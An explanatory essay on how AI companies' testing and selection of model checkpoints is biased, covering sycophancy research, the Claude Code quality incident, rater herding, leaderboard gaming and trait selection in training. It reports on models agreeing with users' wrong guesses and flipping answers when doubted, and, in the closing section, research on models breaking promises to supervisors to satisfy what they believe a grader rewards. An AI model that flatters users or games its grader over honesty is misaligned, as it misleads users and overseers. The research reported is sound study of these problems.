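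Small changes in wording had large effects. Many recent models agreed less when the user ended with "right?", perhaps because their training had discouraged them from giving in to such questions. Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" but 14 points more often when "maybe?" replaced "right?". Every model that clearly resisted "right?" still agreed at least as often as usual when the user stated a preference outright. A tester who tried only the "right?" form might conclude that the problem had gone away.

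The decisions in Parikh's experiment had no correct answer, so agreeing with the user wasn't necessarily a mistake. Other researchers have found similar effects with other kinds of prompt:

- Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, compared statements with questions in experiments at the UK AI Security Institute. According to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, they used 440 variations of prompts on models including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and turning a statement into a question reduced the bias towards agreement by 24%.
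- Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found that six models moved further towards the user's position when the user sounded more committed to it. This seems to conflict with Parikh's finding that "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?", so the effect of sounding confident probably depends on the exact phrasing.
- *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports how often two open models gave the answer that matched an opinion the user had stated. The rate was 59.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 84% for Qwen 3 32B.

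The gap between Gemma and Qwen matters for comparing checkpoints. If one checkpoint follows the user's opinion more than another, it may agree more with the same tester on the same prompt, even when the tester favours neither checkpoint. A tester who takes agreement as a sign of understanding will then rate that checkpoint higher.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied what happens inside a model when a user states an opinion. A small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, pass the opinion forward before the model has retrieved an answer, and the opinion biases what the model retrieves. When the researchers disabled those heads, the model agreed with users much less, and its factual accuracy hardly changed. A challenge such as "Are you sure?" worked through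 different heads, which suppressed the model's original correct answer.

These experiments concern opinions about the subject of the conversation, so they don't show what happens when a tester tells a model that it is the new and improved version. But testers often have opinions about the subject, since many try a model on problems from their own work.

### Two colleagues and one checkpoint

Suppose a company has trained a checkpoint to be better at debugging. Joan, who helped make the change, is hopeful. Pete is doubtful because he has seen two earlier attempts at improvement fail. Both try the checkpoint on the same bug. A sales report leaves out some orders from the last evening of each month because the server and the shop are in different time zones.

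Joan pastes in the code, a failing test and the server's settings, and asks what could make the orders disappear. The checkpoint incorrectly identifies the database query as the cause. Joan decides she hasn't explained the problem well enough, so she edits her message to include the exact time of a missing order and runs it again. This time the checkpoint finds the time-zone error. She saves the conversation, which no longer contains the first attempt, and reports that the new version found a difficult bug from a single example.

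Pete pastes in only the code and says he thinks the date filter stops a day too early. The checkpoint agrees and rewrites the filter, but the orders are still missing. He asks the model if it is sure. It apologises and suggests the cause is a rounding error, which is also wrong. Pete gives up and reports that the new version agreed with his bad guess, then changed its answer as soon as he questioned it.

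Both reports are accurate, but the conversations differed from the first message, in which Joan supplied evidence and Pete supplied a theory. They diverged further after the first wrong answer, when Joan added a useful fact and Pete expressed only doubt, which can be enough to change a model's answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues in which just asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Joan also ended the conversation after a success, whereas Pete ended it after a failure.

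Pete's doubts made his test useful, because he found that the checkpoint accepts a wrong diagnosis, and some customers will give it one. But neither report is much evidence of whether the checkpoint is better than the previous version, which might have responded the same way to the same prompts.

### Blind readers and fixed prompts

If the company hid the model's name and gave finished transcripts to someone who took no part in the tests, that reader couldn't add half a point because a version is new, but the transcripts themselves could still be biased. If Joan had used the new version and Pete the old one, the reader would see a success and a failure and, judging them fairly, would wrongly conclude that the new version was better. The same thing can happen when a single tester takes more trouble over the version they hope will win. Similarly, a spectator who didn't know von Osten's questions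 could have counted the horse's taps without bias and would still have recorded the right answers.

A careful reader might notice that Pete's prompt contained a wrong guess, or that Joan's was unusually thorough, but can't tell what the checkpoint would have said to a different prompt and may never see the attempts Joan discarded. To keep expectations from favouring one version during the conversation, the company has to hide which version is being tested from the person who writes the prompts.

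Another option is to give both versions the same fixed prompts and the same number of attempts, which keeps a tester's hopes from changing the prompts during testing. Whoever chooses the prompts can still favour the promised improvement, so it is better to choose them before anyone knows what the new version is supposed to do well.

With fixed prompts, testers can't follow up an interesting answer. Joan's second message depended on the checkpoint's first mistake, so a follow-up written in advance might have made no sense. Fixed prompts also test only for problems that someone has already thought of. Pfungst learned from controlled trials that Hans depended on the questioner, but he had to watch von Osten at work to discover the tiny head movements that Hans was responding to.

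## Who the testers are and how they influence one another

Hopes and badly chosen prompts can mislead a tester who works alone. The mistakes of a company's many testers cancel out only if the testers use the product as customers do and form their opinions independently. Company staff often fall short on both counts.

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive or less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three separate changes to the harness. The underlying models stayed the same.

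On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On high, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster on medium for most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

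The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, to make it quicker and cheaper to resume. Instead, the software cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, and the model continued with hardly any record of why it had done things. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

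On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, and added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The model was to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. The limit had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the evaluations Anthropic chose to run had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

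The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't form a clear pattern. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the 26 March bug especially hard to reproduce. One, which changed how messages queued on the server, ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug had already got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and dogfooding, and finding its cause took more than a week.

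Some users backed their complaints with data. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. InfoQ also reports that internal testing caught none of the three problems, partly because staff were using different builds. That is a little unfair about the first change, because Anthropic had measured the loss of intelligence and decided that the extra speed was worth it, though its customers disagreed.

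### Why more dogfooding would not have helped

Anthropic missed the faults mainly because its staff and internal tests rarely encountered the conditions in which the problems appeared, or did not encounter them often enough to notice. Nothing in its account suggests expectation bias, meaning that staff rated Claude Code too highly because they knew what the changes were for. A tester who knew nothing about the changes would have missed the bug just as easily on the same build, and the automated evaluations, which are not subject to this bias, also missed the fault in the new prompt.

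If a fault appears in a fraction p of sessions, the chance that at least one of n sessions contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A fault that appears in one session in 100 therefore has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 sessions. But if the testers' build suppresses the fault, p is zero for them, and no number of sessions will reveal it. Someone also has to recognise the fault, and a single session in which the model forgets something looks much like an ordinary mistake.

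The length limit was also hard to detect because the drop it caused was small. If the 3% drop meant 77 successes in 100 tasks instead of 80, a company would need to try about 2,900 separate tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Staff may well complete that many tasks in several weeks, but they don't record the results, and they weren't comparing two versions on similar work. The company would need fewer tasks if it ran the same ones on both versions, which is one reason a formal evaluation can find a small decline that nobody notices.

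Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code, instead of the version for testing new features. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and to gradually roll out changes that might reduce intelligence. The company thanked the users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples, and credited them with making it possible to find and fix the problems.

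Staff who use the public build run the same software as customers but use it differently. In Willison's interview, Cat Wu says new users like the Claude Code screen that shows each change to a file and asks them to approve it. Almost everyone at Anthropic uses "auto mode", in which a second model checks the agent's actions and approves most of them. Wu thinks the team could probably remove the tool behind the screen without harming these users. The team has kept it because it knows new users like the screen. If the team had relied on dogfooding alone, it might have removed the tool and heard no complaints from staff.

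Wu's habits were also a poor guide to demand for another feature, remote control, which lets people direct a session on their laptop from their phone. She never needed it and didn't fully understand why others would. After its release, many users told her that they left their laptops plugged in at night and worked from the couch. Plenty of her colleagues liked the feature too, so a larger group of staff would have corrected her impression. Adding more staff doesn't correct for habits that nearly all of them share, so a company needs outside testers for those.

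### How an opinion spreads through a chat channel

Even a group of staff who closely resembled the customers could mislead a company if they copied one another. A shared chat channel makes this rater contamination easy, because everyone can read the first impressions as soon as someone posts them. In Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It*, Wu said that the team's feedback channel received a message every five minutes. According to Willison's interview, Anthropic also keeps most of its Slack channels open to the whole company. Open channels are good for collecting bugs, because an engineer can see at once that someone else has had the same problem.

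If 20 people at a company try a new checkpoint on the same morning, the first to post might write that it "pushes back more" than the old one. Anyone who reads this before trying the checkpoint knows what to look for and will probably find an example, since most models sometimes disagree with the user. A second person might then post such an example, and a third might write "same here". A colleague who arrives after lunch would see three reports that the model pushes back more, although the last two might not have been posted without the first.

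People who disagree may stay silent. Someone who noticed no difference has little to report, and someone who found the new checkpoint worse may suspect their own prompts or may not want to spoil a colleague's launch. Suppose 8 of the 20 testers think the checkpoint is better, 8 see no difference and 4 think it is worse. If 6 of the first group post and 1 person from each of the others does, 75% of the posts are favourable, although only 40% of the testers think the checkpoint is better. The posts are skewed in this way even if nobody has changed their mind. A manager or the next tester who reads the channel would greatly overestimate how many staff think the checkpoint is better.

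Testers in a shared channel may also judge the same few outputs. Anthropic connected Claude Mythos Preview to a bot in its main social channel, where it replied to staff and made jokes. If 100 people decide the model is funny after seeing the same good joke, their opinions are all based on one output.

### Early votes and hit songs

No published experiment seems to have measured this kind of contamination among an AI company's staff, but researchers have tested the effect of other people's opinions on a large scale elsewhere. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's *Social influence bias* (2013) describes a five-month experiment on a news website where readers voted comments up or down. The researchers randomly raised or lowered the early ratings of some comments and left others alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Because the comments were chosen at random, those whose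 ratings were raised were no better on average than the rest.

The next person to see a comment with an artificially good rating was 32% more likely to vote for it. If one reader in 20 would normally have voted for it, about one in 15 would do so after seeing the inflated rating. The effect accumulated as more people voted, and these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average.

Artificially bad ratings had no such lasting effect. They attracted more negative votes, but also positive votes from people who apparently wanted to correct them, and the two roughly cancelled out. If staff behave similarly, early praise for a new checkpoint would bias the feedback for longer than an early complaint. But Duncan Watts, a sociologist who was not involved in the study, suggested to MIT News that the asymmetry could come from a generally positive mood on that website. Staff may also be in a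 positive mood in the week before a launch, though on other projects they may tend to complain.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says that he and his co-authors found little evidence that a good early rating had simply brought out more of the people who tend to upvote. The altered ratings drew more votes overall, but they also changed how the same kinds of people voted, so at least part of the effect was a real change of opinion. In a chat channel, a company might therefore have to deal with both changes of opinion and some testers posting more than others.

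The herding also depended on the subject. It occurred in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics, IT, "fun" or general news. IT is the closest of these to software, so the result may not carry over to engineers discussing a bug. Whether a model feels thoughtful or pleasant is more subjective, so opinions about it might be more prone to herding, but "fun" is subjective too and showed no herding. The researchers had no firm explanation for the pattern.

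An earlier experiment gives a better idea of how a group's verdict could have turned out differently. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random into eight "worlds", each starting with no downloads, and also showed them how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

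The eight worlds differed more in which songs became popular than separate groups of people who chose independently did, so popularity did not depend only on the songs. Watts recalls, in a book quoted by Cornell Alumni Magazine, that one song came first in one world and fortieth in another. In all eight worlds, popular songs were also further ahead of unpopular ones than they were among the people who chose alone. In a second experiment, the researchers made other people's choices more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity, and the results became more unequal and less predictable.

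Quality still mattered. The songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' popularity rankings, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. A channel full of praise would probably not get a terrible checkpoint chosen, but it could more easily settle the choice between two decent ones.

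Salganik and colleagues point out that people seem to agree more when they know more about each other's choices. Anyone who saw only one of the worlds would have seen a clear set of hits and might have thought them inevitable. An AI company usually sees only one world, because all its testers share a channel. It could copy the experiment by dividing testers at random among several channels for the first few days. If testers in different channels reached different verdicts on the same checkpoint, the company would know not to put much trust in any of those verdicts.

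Unlike colleagues testing a model, the participants were strangers who took part once, couldn't talk to each other and had no stake in the songs. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, and it may be stronger among colleagues too. But staff who use a model for weeks learn far more about it than a teenager does from hearing a song once.

### What sixteen opinions are worth

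Statisticians can express the cost of shared opinions as an effective sample size, the number of independent raters who would give an equally precise average. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If every rating has the same variance s², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r, then the average of n ratings has a variance of

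(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent ratings has a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Sixteen raters with a correlation r of 0.3 provide about as much information as three independent raters, since 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.3) is about 2.9. Adding more raters hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

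| Correlation between raters' errors | 4 raters | 16 raters | 100 raters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If each tester's noise has a standard deviation of one point and everyone judges independently, the average over 25 testers has a standard error of 0.2 points. If the testers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to 0.57, and going from 25 testers to 100 only lowers it to 0.55. Reducing the correlation helps much more: the average over 16 testers with a correlation of 0.1 has about half the variance of the average over 100 testers with a correlation of 0.3. The simplest way to reduce it is to have everyone write down a verdict before reading anyone else's.

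The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has published the correlation for an AI company's staff. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, provides a rough estimate for people in general. Kohli used language questions, each with answers from 100 people, and estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the type of question. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. Colleagues who share a channel, similar tastes and an upcoming launch may well be more correlated than these people were.

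Language models did worse as judges. Kohli found that nine models from seven developers were worth only 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while the expected rate with independent errors was about 0.02%. A company that adds a panel of AI judges to its staff testers may therefore be adding fewer independent opinions than it thinks.

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single member. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim also warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) that the effective number describes how much information the group has lost and can't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

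A company can't work out r for its staff from a single comparison, because testers who all prefer the same checkpoint may share an error or may all be right. It would need their verdicts on many past comparisons where it later learned the right answer. The formula also misses constant errors, such as every tester adding half a point for newness, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation.

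### A model describes itself after reading the channel

Companies rarely publish what their staff write about an unreleased model, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has an "Impressions" section that draws on observations from staff in a variety of roles. It is the first such section in an Anthropic system card. Anthropic was not releasing the model to the public, so most people would never form their own impression of it, and the company wanted to describe aspects of the model's character that formal evaluations often miss.

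Staff disagreed about the model's dense writing, which some found quick to read and others struggled to unpack. Engineers who left it alone for hours with a large task were impressed, but some who worked alongside it step by step thought it too slow and got less out of it. Severe herding might have erased these differences or left Anthropic with only praise to publish.

Anthropic then gave the model access to internal Slack discussions about the model and asked it to describe its own patterns of behaviour. It described itself as an opinionated collaborator that holds its ground, writes densely and assumes that readers share its context. In one run, it called itself "a sharp collaborator with strong opinions and a compression habit". Anthropic notes that the answers were consistent across separate runs.

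The model had read what the staff wrote, so the staff, the model and the model's other instances are not three independent sources. A person who read the same messages could have written a similar description without ever using the model, so the agreement between the model and the staff is weak evidence that either is right. If staff in the channel had exaggerated a trait because of one early post, the model's self-description could easily have repeated the exaggeration.

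The agreement between instances adds little further evidence, because they had the same weights and, as far as the card indicates, access to the same kind of material. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 even between two AI judges from separate training runs that differed only in the random seed. Instances of one model don't have even that difference. Their consistency does suggest that the description wasn't a fluke of one run.

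Anthropic asks readers to treat the section as illustrative and warns that even confident statements in it depend on who was talking to the model and in what setting, and might not hold elsewhere. It adds that the model's accounts of itself tend to be "overly crisp stories", and that many of the patterns may be less consistent than the summary implies. A related problem came up when Anthropic asked the model whether it endorsed its constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants it to behave. All 25 responses included the point that it is circular to ask a model to judge the principles that shaped it.

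A more independent test would be to have instances that had never seen the discussions describe themselves, and then compare the two versions. A model's account of itself could still reflect its training more than its behaviour, so measuring the behaviour directly would be better. Anthropic came close to doing this for one trait, the model's tendency to try to end conversations early, which staff had noticed. Separately, Anthropic ran 200 conversations between instances of the model, and 55% of them ended in circular discussion of how they couldn't conclude. Talking to another instance is different from talking to a person, but the count didn't depend on what anyone had written in Slack.

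The day after it published the card, Anthropic corrected a small mistake in the same section. The section had listed a quote from the older Claude Opus 4.6 among the noteworthy things Claude Mythos Preview had written.

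## How choosing by rating selects for traits that please the testers

Biased ratings matter because companies use them to choose which version to release. If testers slightly overrate versions that have a certain trait, the top-rated version will usually have more of that trait than its rivals, even if nobody meant to select for it. A simple calculation shows how this happens and why adding testers doesn't prevent it.

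### A formula for the rating

The earlier sum of merit, shared taste, expectation and noise needs two more details before it can produce numbers: how much of the pleasing trait each version has, and how much the testers care about it. The rating becomes

rating = quality + b × trait + c × new + noise

- Quality is what the earlier sum called merit, and noise means the same as before.
- Trait is how much the version has of something the testers enjoy, such as dry humour. It is in standard deviations above or below the average candidate.
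- b is the testers' shared taste, the number of points they add for each standard deviation of the trait, beyond any good it does for users.
- New is 1 if the testers know that the version is the new one, and 0 otherwise.
- c is expectation bias, the number of points they add for knowing this.

Nobody has published values of b or c for an AI company's staff. The values below are invented, so the results illustrate how selection works but don't estimate its strength at any company.

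### Ten candidates and a shared taste

Suppose a company has ten new checkpoints and releases the one with the highest rating. Quality, trait and noise vary independently, and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The trait is dry humour, which the testers like, and b is 0.5, so one standard deviation of humour raises the rating half as much as one standard deviation of quality. All ten checkpoints are equally new, so newness doesn't affect their ranking and c can be 0.

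The variance of the ratings is 1 + 0.5² + 1 = 2.25, so their standard deviation is 1.5. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's rating is on average about 2.31 points above the mean. Quality, humour and noise contribute to this lead in proportion to their shares of the variance. Quality and noise each contribute 1.03 points, and humour contributes 0.26. Each standard deviation of humour adds half a point to the rating, so the winner is on average 0.51 standard deviations funnier than the average candidate.

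The company has still made a good choice. The winner's quality is 1.03 points above average, and it would have been only slightly higher, at 1.09, if the testers had been indifferent to humour. The main effect of their taste is that the released model is noticeably funnier, although the company only wanted a better one.

Adding raters reduces the noise, which had been obscuring differences in both quality and humour. The winner then has more of both:

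| Independent raters per checkpoint | Winner's quality above average | Winner's trait above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| So many that no noise is left | 1.38 | 0.69 |

A company that recruits more staff raters gets a better model, but it also selects more strongly for whatever those staff all like. Raters who copy one another's opinions remove less noise than is assumed in the table. A company that uses the vibe check to reject faulty checkpoints, rather than to pick a favourite, would also select less strongly for what the staff like.

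Humour matters much more when the candidates are close in quality, as they often are by the time of a vibe check, and the company then chooses mostly on humour. If the standard deviation of quality among the ten candidates is only 0.3, but they still differ in humour as much as before, a single rater's favourite is 0.12 points better than average and 0.66 standard deviations funnier. Without noise, it is 0.24 points better and 1.32 standard deviations funnier.

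A trait can spread even when it tends to come with lower quality. With the original ten candidates and one rater, if the correlation between humour and quality were −0.3, the winner would still be funnier than average by 0.22 standard deviations, because the testers' liking for humour outweighs the small drop in quality that usually comes with it.

The effect can also build up over several releases. If each release starts from the last winner, ten new candidates vary around it as much as the first ten varied, and the testers' taste stays the same, then each release adds 0.51 standard deviations of humour with one rater per candidate. After five releases, the model would be about 2.6 standard deviations funnier than the average first-round candidate, and only about one in 200 candidates drawn the same way as the first ten would be as funny. Staff who compared each release only with the previous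 one might not notice how much the model had changed.

Any of these assumptions could fail. Testers may tire of the jokes, which would lower b, or someone may notice the drift and train against it. The trait may also disappear when the company moves to a new base model, unless the engineers reuse data or a training recipe that produces it.

### Two identical models, one of them new

Expectation bias doesn't affect the choice among ten equally new checkpoints, but it does when testers compare a new version with the one already on sale. Suppose the two versions are identical, each rating has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and testers add half a point to the version they know is new (c = 0.5).

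Both ratings contain noise, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The new version's half-point advantage is about 0.35 standard deviations, so a single rater prefers it about 64% of the time. If 16 independent raters score both versions, the noise in each average is a quarter as large. The same half-point advantage is then 1.41 standard deviations of the difference, and the new version gets the higher average about 92% of the time. With c at 0.25, those percentages would be 57% and 76%.

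The company loses nothing by choosing one of two identical models, but the same bias can make it replace a model with a worse one. The table also includes a case where the new version's quality is 0.3 points lower.

| Case | Chance that one rater prefers the new version | Chance that 16 raters prefer it on average |
|---|---|---|
| Identical versions, c = 0.5 | 64% | 92% |
| New version worse by 0.3, c = 0.5 | 56% | 71% |
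| New version worse by 0.3, c = 0 | 42% | 20% |

Adding more unbiased raters reduces mistakes, but adding more of these biased raters increases them, because their bias of 0.5 is larger than the real gap of 0.3. If the new version were worse by a whole point, the gap would be larger than the bias, and adding raters would reduce mistakes again.

### Why the winner disappoints

The top-rated checkpoint is usually worse than its rating suggests, even if its testers are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studied this problem in business decisions, where managers estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Choosing this way favors options that were overestimated by chance as well as options that are good.

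In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who picks that option expects a gain of 0.85 on average and gets nothing. The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, because luck then has less influence on which one wins. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54, rather than 0.22, when neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation.

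In the example with ten checkpoints and one rater, the winner's rating is 2.31 points above average, but its quality is only 1.03 points above. Luck accounts for 1.03 points of the difference and the testers' taste for the other 0.26. If a second group of testers with the same taste rated only the winner, their ratings would be about 1.28 points above average, because the luck would be gone but their liking for the trait would still raise the rating. A company should therefore not judge the quality of its chosen checkpoint by the ratings used to choose it.

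Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what was plausible beforehand. If half the variance in the ratings came from noise and half from quality, the company would halve each rating's distance from the average. This would make the estimate of the winner's quality more realistic, but the same checkpoint would still win, because all ten ratings would move toward the average by the same proportion. The adjustment also wouldn't correct for the testers' taste unless the company had an estimate of b. If there were enough raters to eliminate the noise, a company that didn't know about the taste would see no reason to adjust the ratings and would still overestimate the winner by 0.34 points.

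### Twenty-seven variants on a public leaderboard

Choosing the best of several variants has had visible effects on Chatbot Arena, a website that publicly ranks models by users' votes. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The anonymity should keep expectation bias small, and the large number of votes reduces noise. The voters aren't company staff, but they can share tastes, and a company that enters many variants and keeps the most popular one selects for those tastes.

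*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site had let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models. In a simulation, testing ten variants and keeping the best raised the top score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

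Singh and colleagues also warn that the version of a model on the leaderboard may differ from the one the public can use, and cite reports about Llama 4. Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, but released a different one. Anyone who chose Maverick because of its ranking was relying on votes for another version.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every score and limit each company to a small number of private variants at a time, such as three. The best of three draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten and about 2.0 for the best of 27. A limit of three would therefore cut the expected gain from picking the top scorer by more than half, if all 27 of Meta's variants were competing for the same release. Some may have been models of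 different sizes, or early tests that Meta never considered releasing. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, though they disclosed this.

The study doesn't separate luck from voters' taste, so it can't show how much of a winning variant's score came from traits that please voters. But it does show that hiding the models' names and collecting many votes doesn't make a score trustworthy when a company can keep testing variants until one scores well.

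### Training on feedback

A company choosing among finished checkpoints makes one decision, limited to the models it already has. If it instead uses the testers' feedback as a reward in reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers after each change, the testers or an automated substitute score them, and the process can repeat thousands of times. A preference that would have had little effect on a single choice can then push the model much further toward the traits testers like than any of the original candidates.

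Singh and colleagues measured part of this effect. They trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena. When the share of training data from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may come from practice on the kinds of questions people ask there, not just from a better match to the voters' tastes.

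Staff opinions can also influence training without becoming a score. Anthropic introduced "character training" with Claude 3 to give the model certain personality traits. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* quotes the company as saying that the process "relies on human researchers closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior." If those researchers prefer one result and adjust the training to favor it, their taste influences the model before there are candidates to choose from.

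The mathematics of selection is the same in both cases. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that is visible in the answers, it is

change in the average trait = covariance of w and s

Here s is how much of the trait an answer has, and w is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For example, if two of four equally likely answers are flattering and a training step raises their probabilities from 25% each to 35% and 30%, their values of w are 1.4 and 1.2, and the other two must average 0.7. The covariance of s and w is 0.15, and the chance of a flattering answer rises by the same amount, from 50% to 65%. The equation holds whether the training rewarded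 flattery or something that happened to accompany it.

It also holds for choosing one checkpoint out of ten. The winner's w is 10, because its share grows from one tenth of the candidates to all of them, and w is 0 for the other nine. The covariance is then the winner's trait value minus the average of the ten.

Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhiker" for a trait that spreads this way without being a target of the reward. They compare hitchhikers to traits that appeared in Dmitry Belyaev's fox experiments, which began in 1959. Belyaev bred the foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

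To test the idea, they trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right during training and ran each version three times. They then checked whether replacing one wrong hint with another changed the model's answer. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time ended up ignoring them. At 75% and 90%, two of the three models in each group ended up following almost every wrong hint, as did one of the three at 50%. The example question had four options, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. That probably explains why the models learned to follow hints only when they were right more often than that.

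This matters for shared taste because a trait can spread even when b is 0. If the best answers in training happen to be warm as well as correct, rewarding correctness can make the model warmer. Testers doing a vibe check may then favour the warmest checkpoint and add to the effect. But the experiment used a model with only half a billion parameters, and the outcome varied between runs with the same settings. The Price equation also describes changes from one checkpoint to the next, and it isn't enough by itself to forecast where training will lead.

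The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its scoring advantage over the alternatives together predicted how it would spread better than its starting frequency alone. Each batch of answers reinforces a behaviour in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its average advantage in reward. A habit found in 20% of answers that scores 0.1 points above average therefore gets the same initial reinforcement as one found in 2% that scores 1 point above. If a habit is already common, it can spread quickly even when raters prefer it only slightly.

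### Models that learn what the grader wants

Besides giving a model particular traits, training can teach it to work out which answers its grader will score highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The grader was the automated process that scores a model's answers.

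A model optimizing for the grader's approval and one following its developers' intentions behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

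The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. In coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader more often on style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, so they had not simply become more willing to follow any instruction in the documents.

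The effect may not occur in every model. Vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. Vigji did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a course, and Olmo's training differed from o3's, so both results may be correct.

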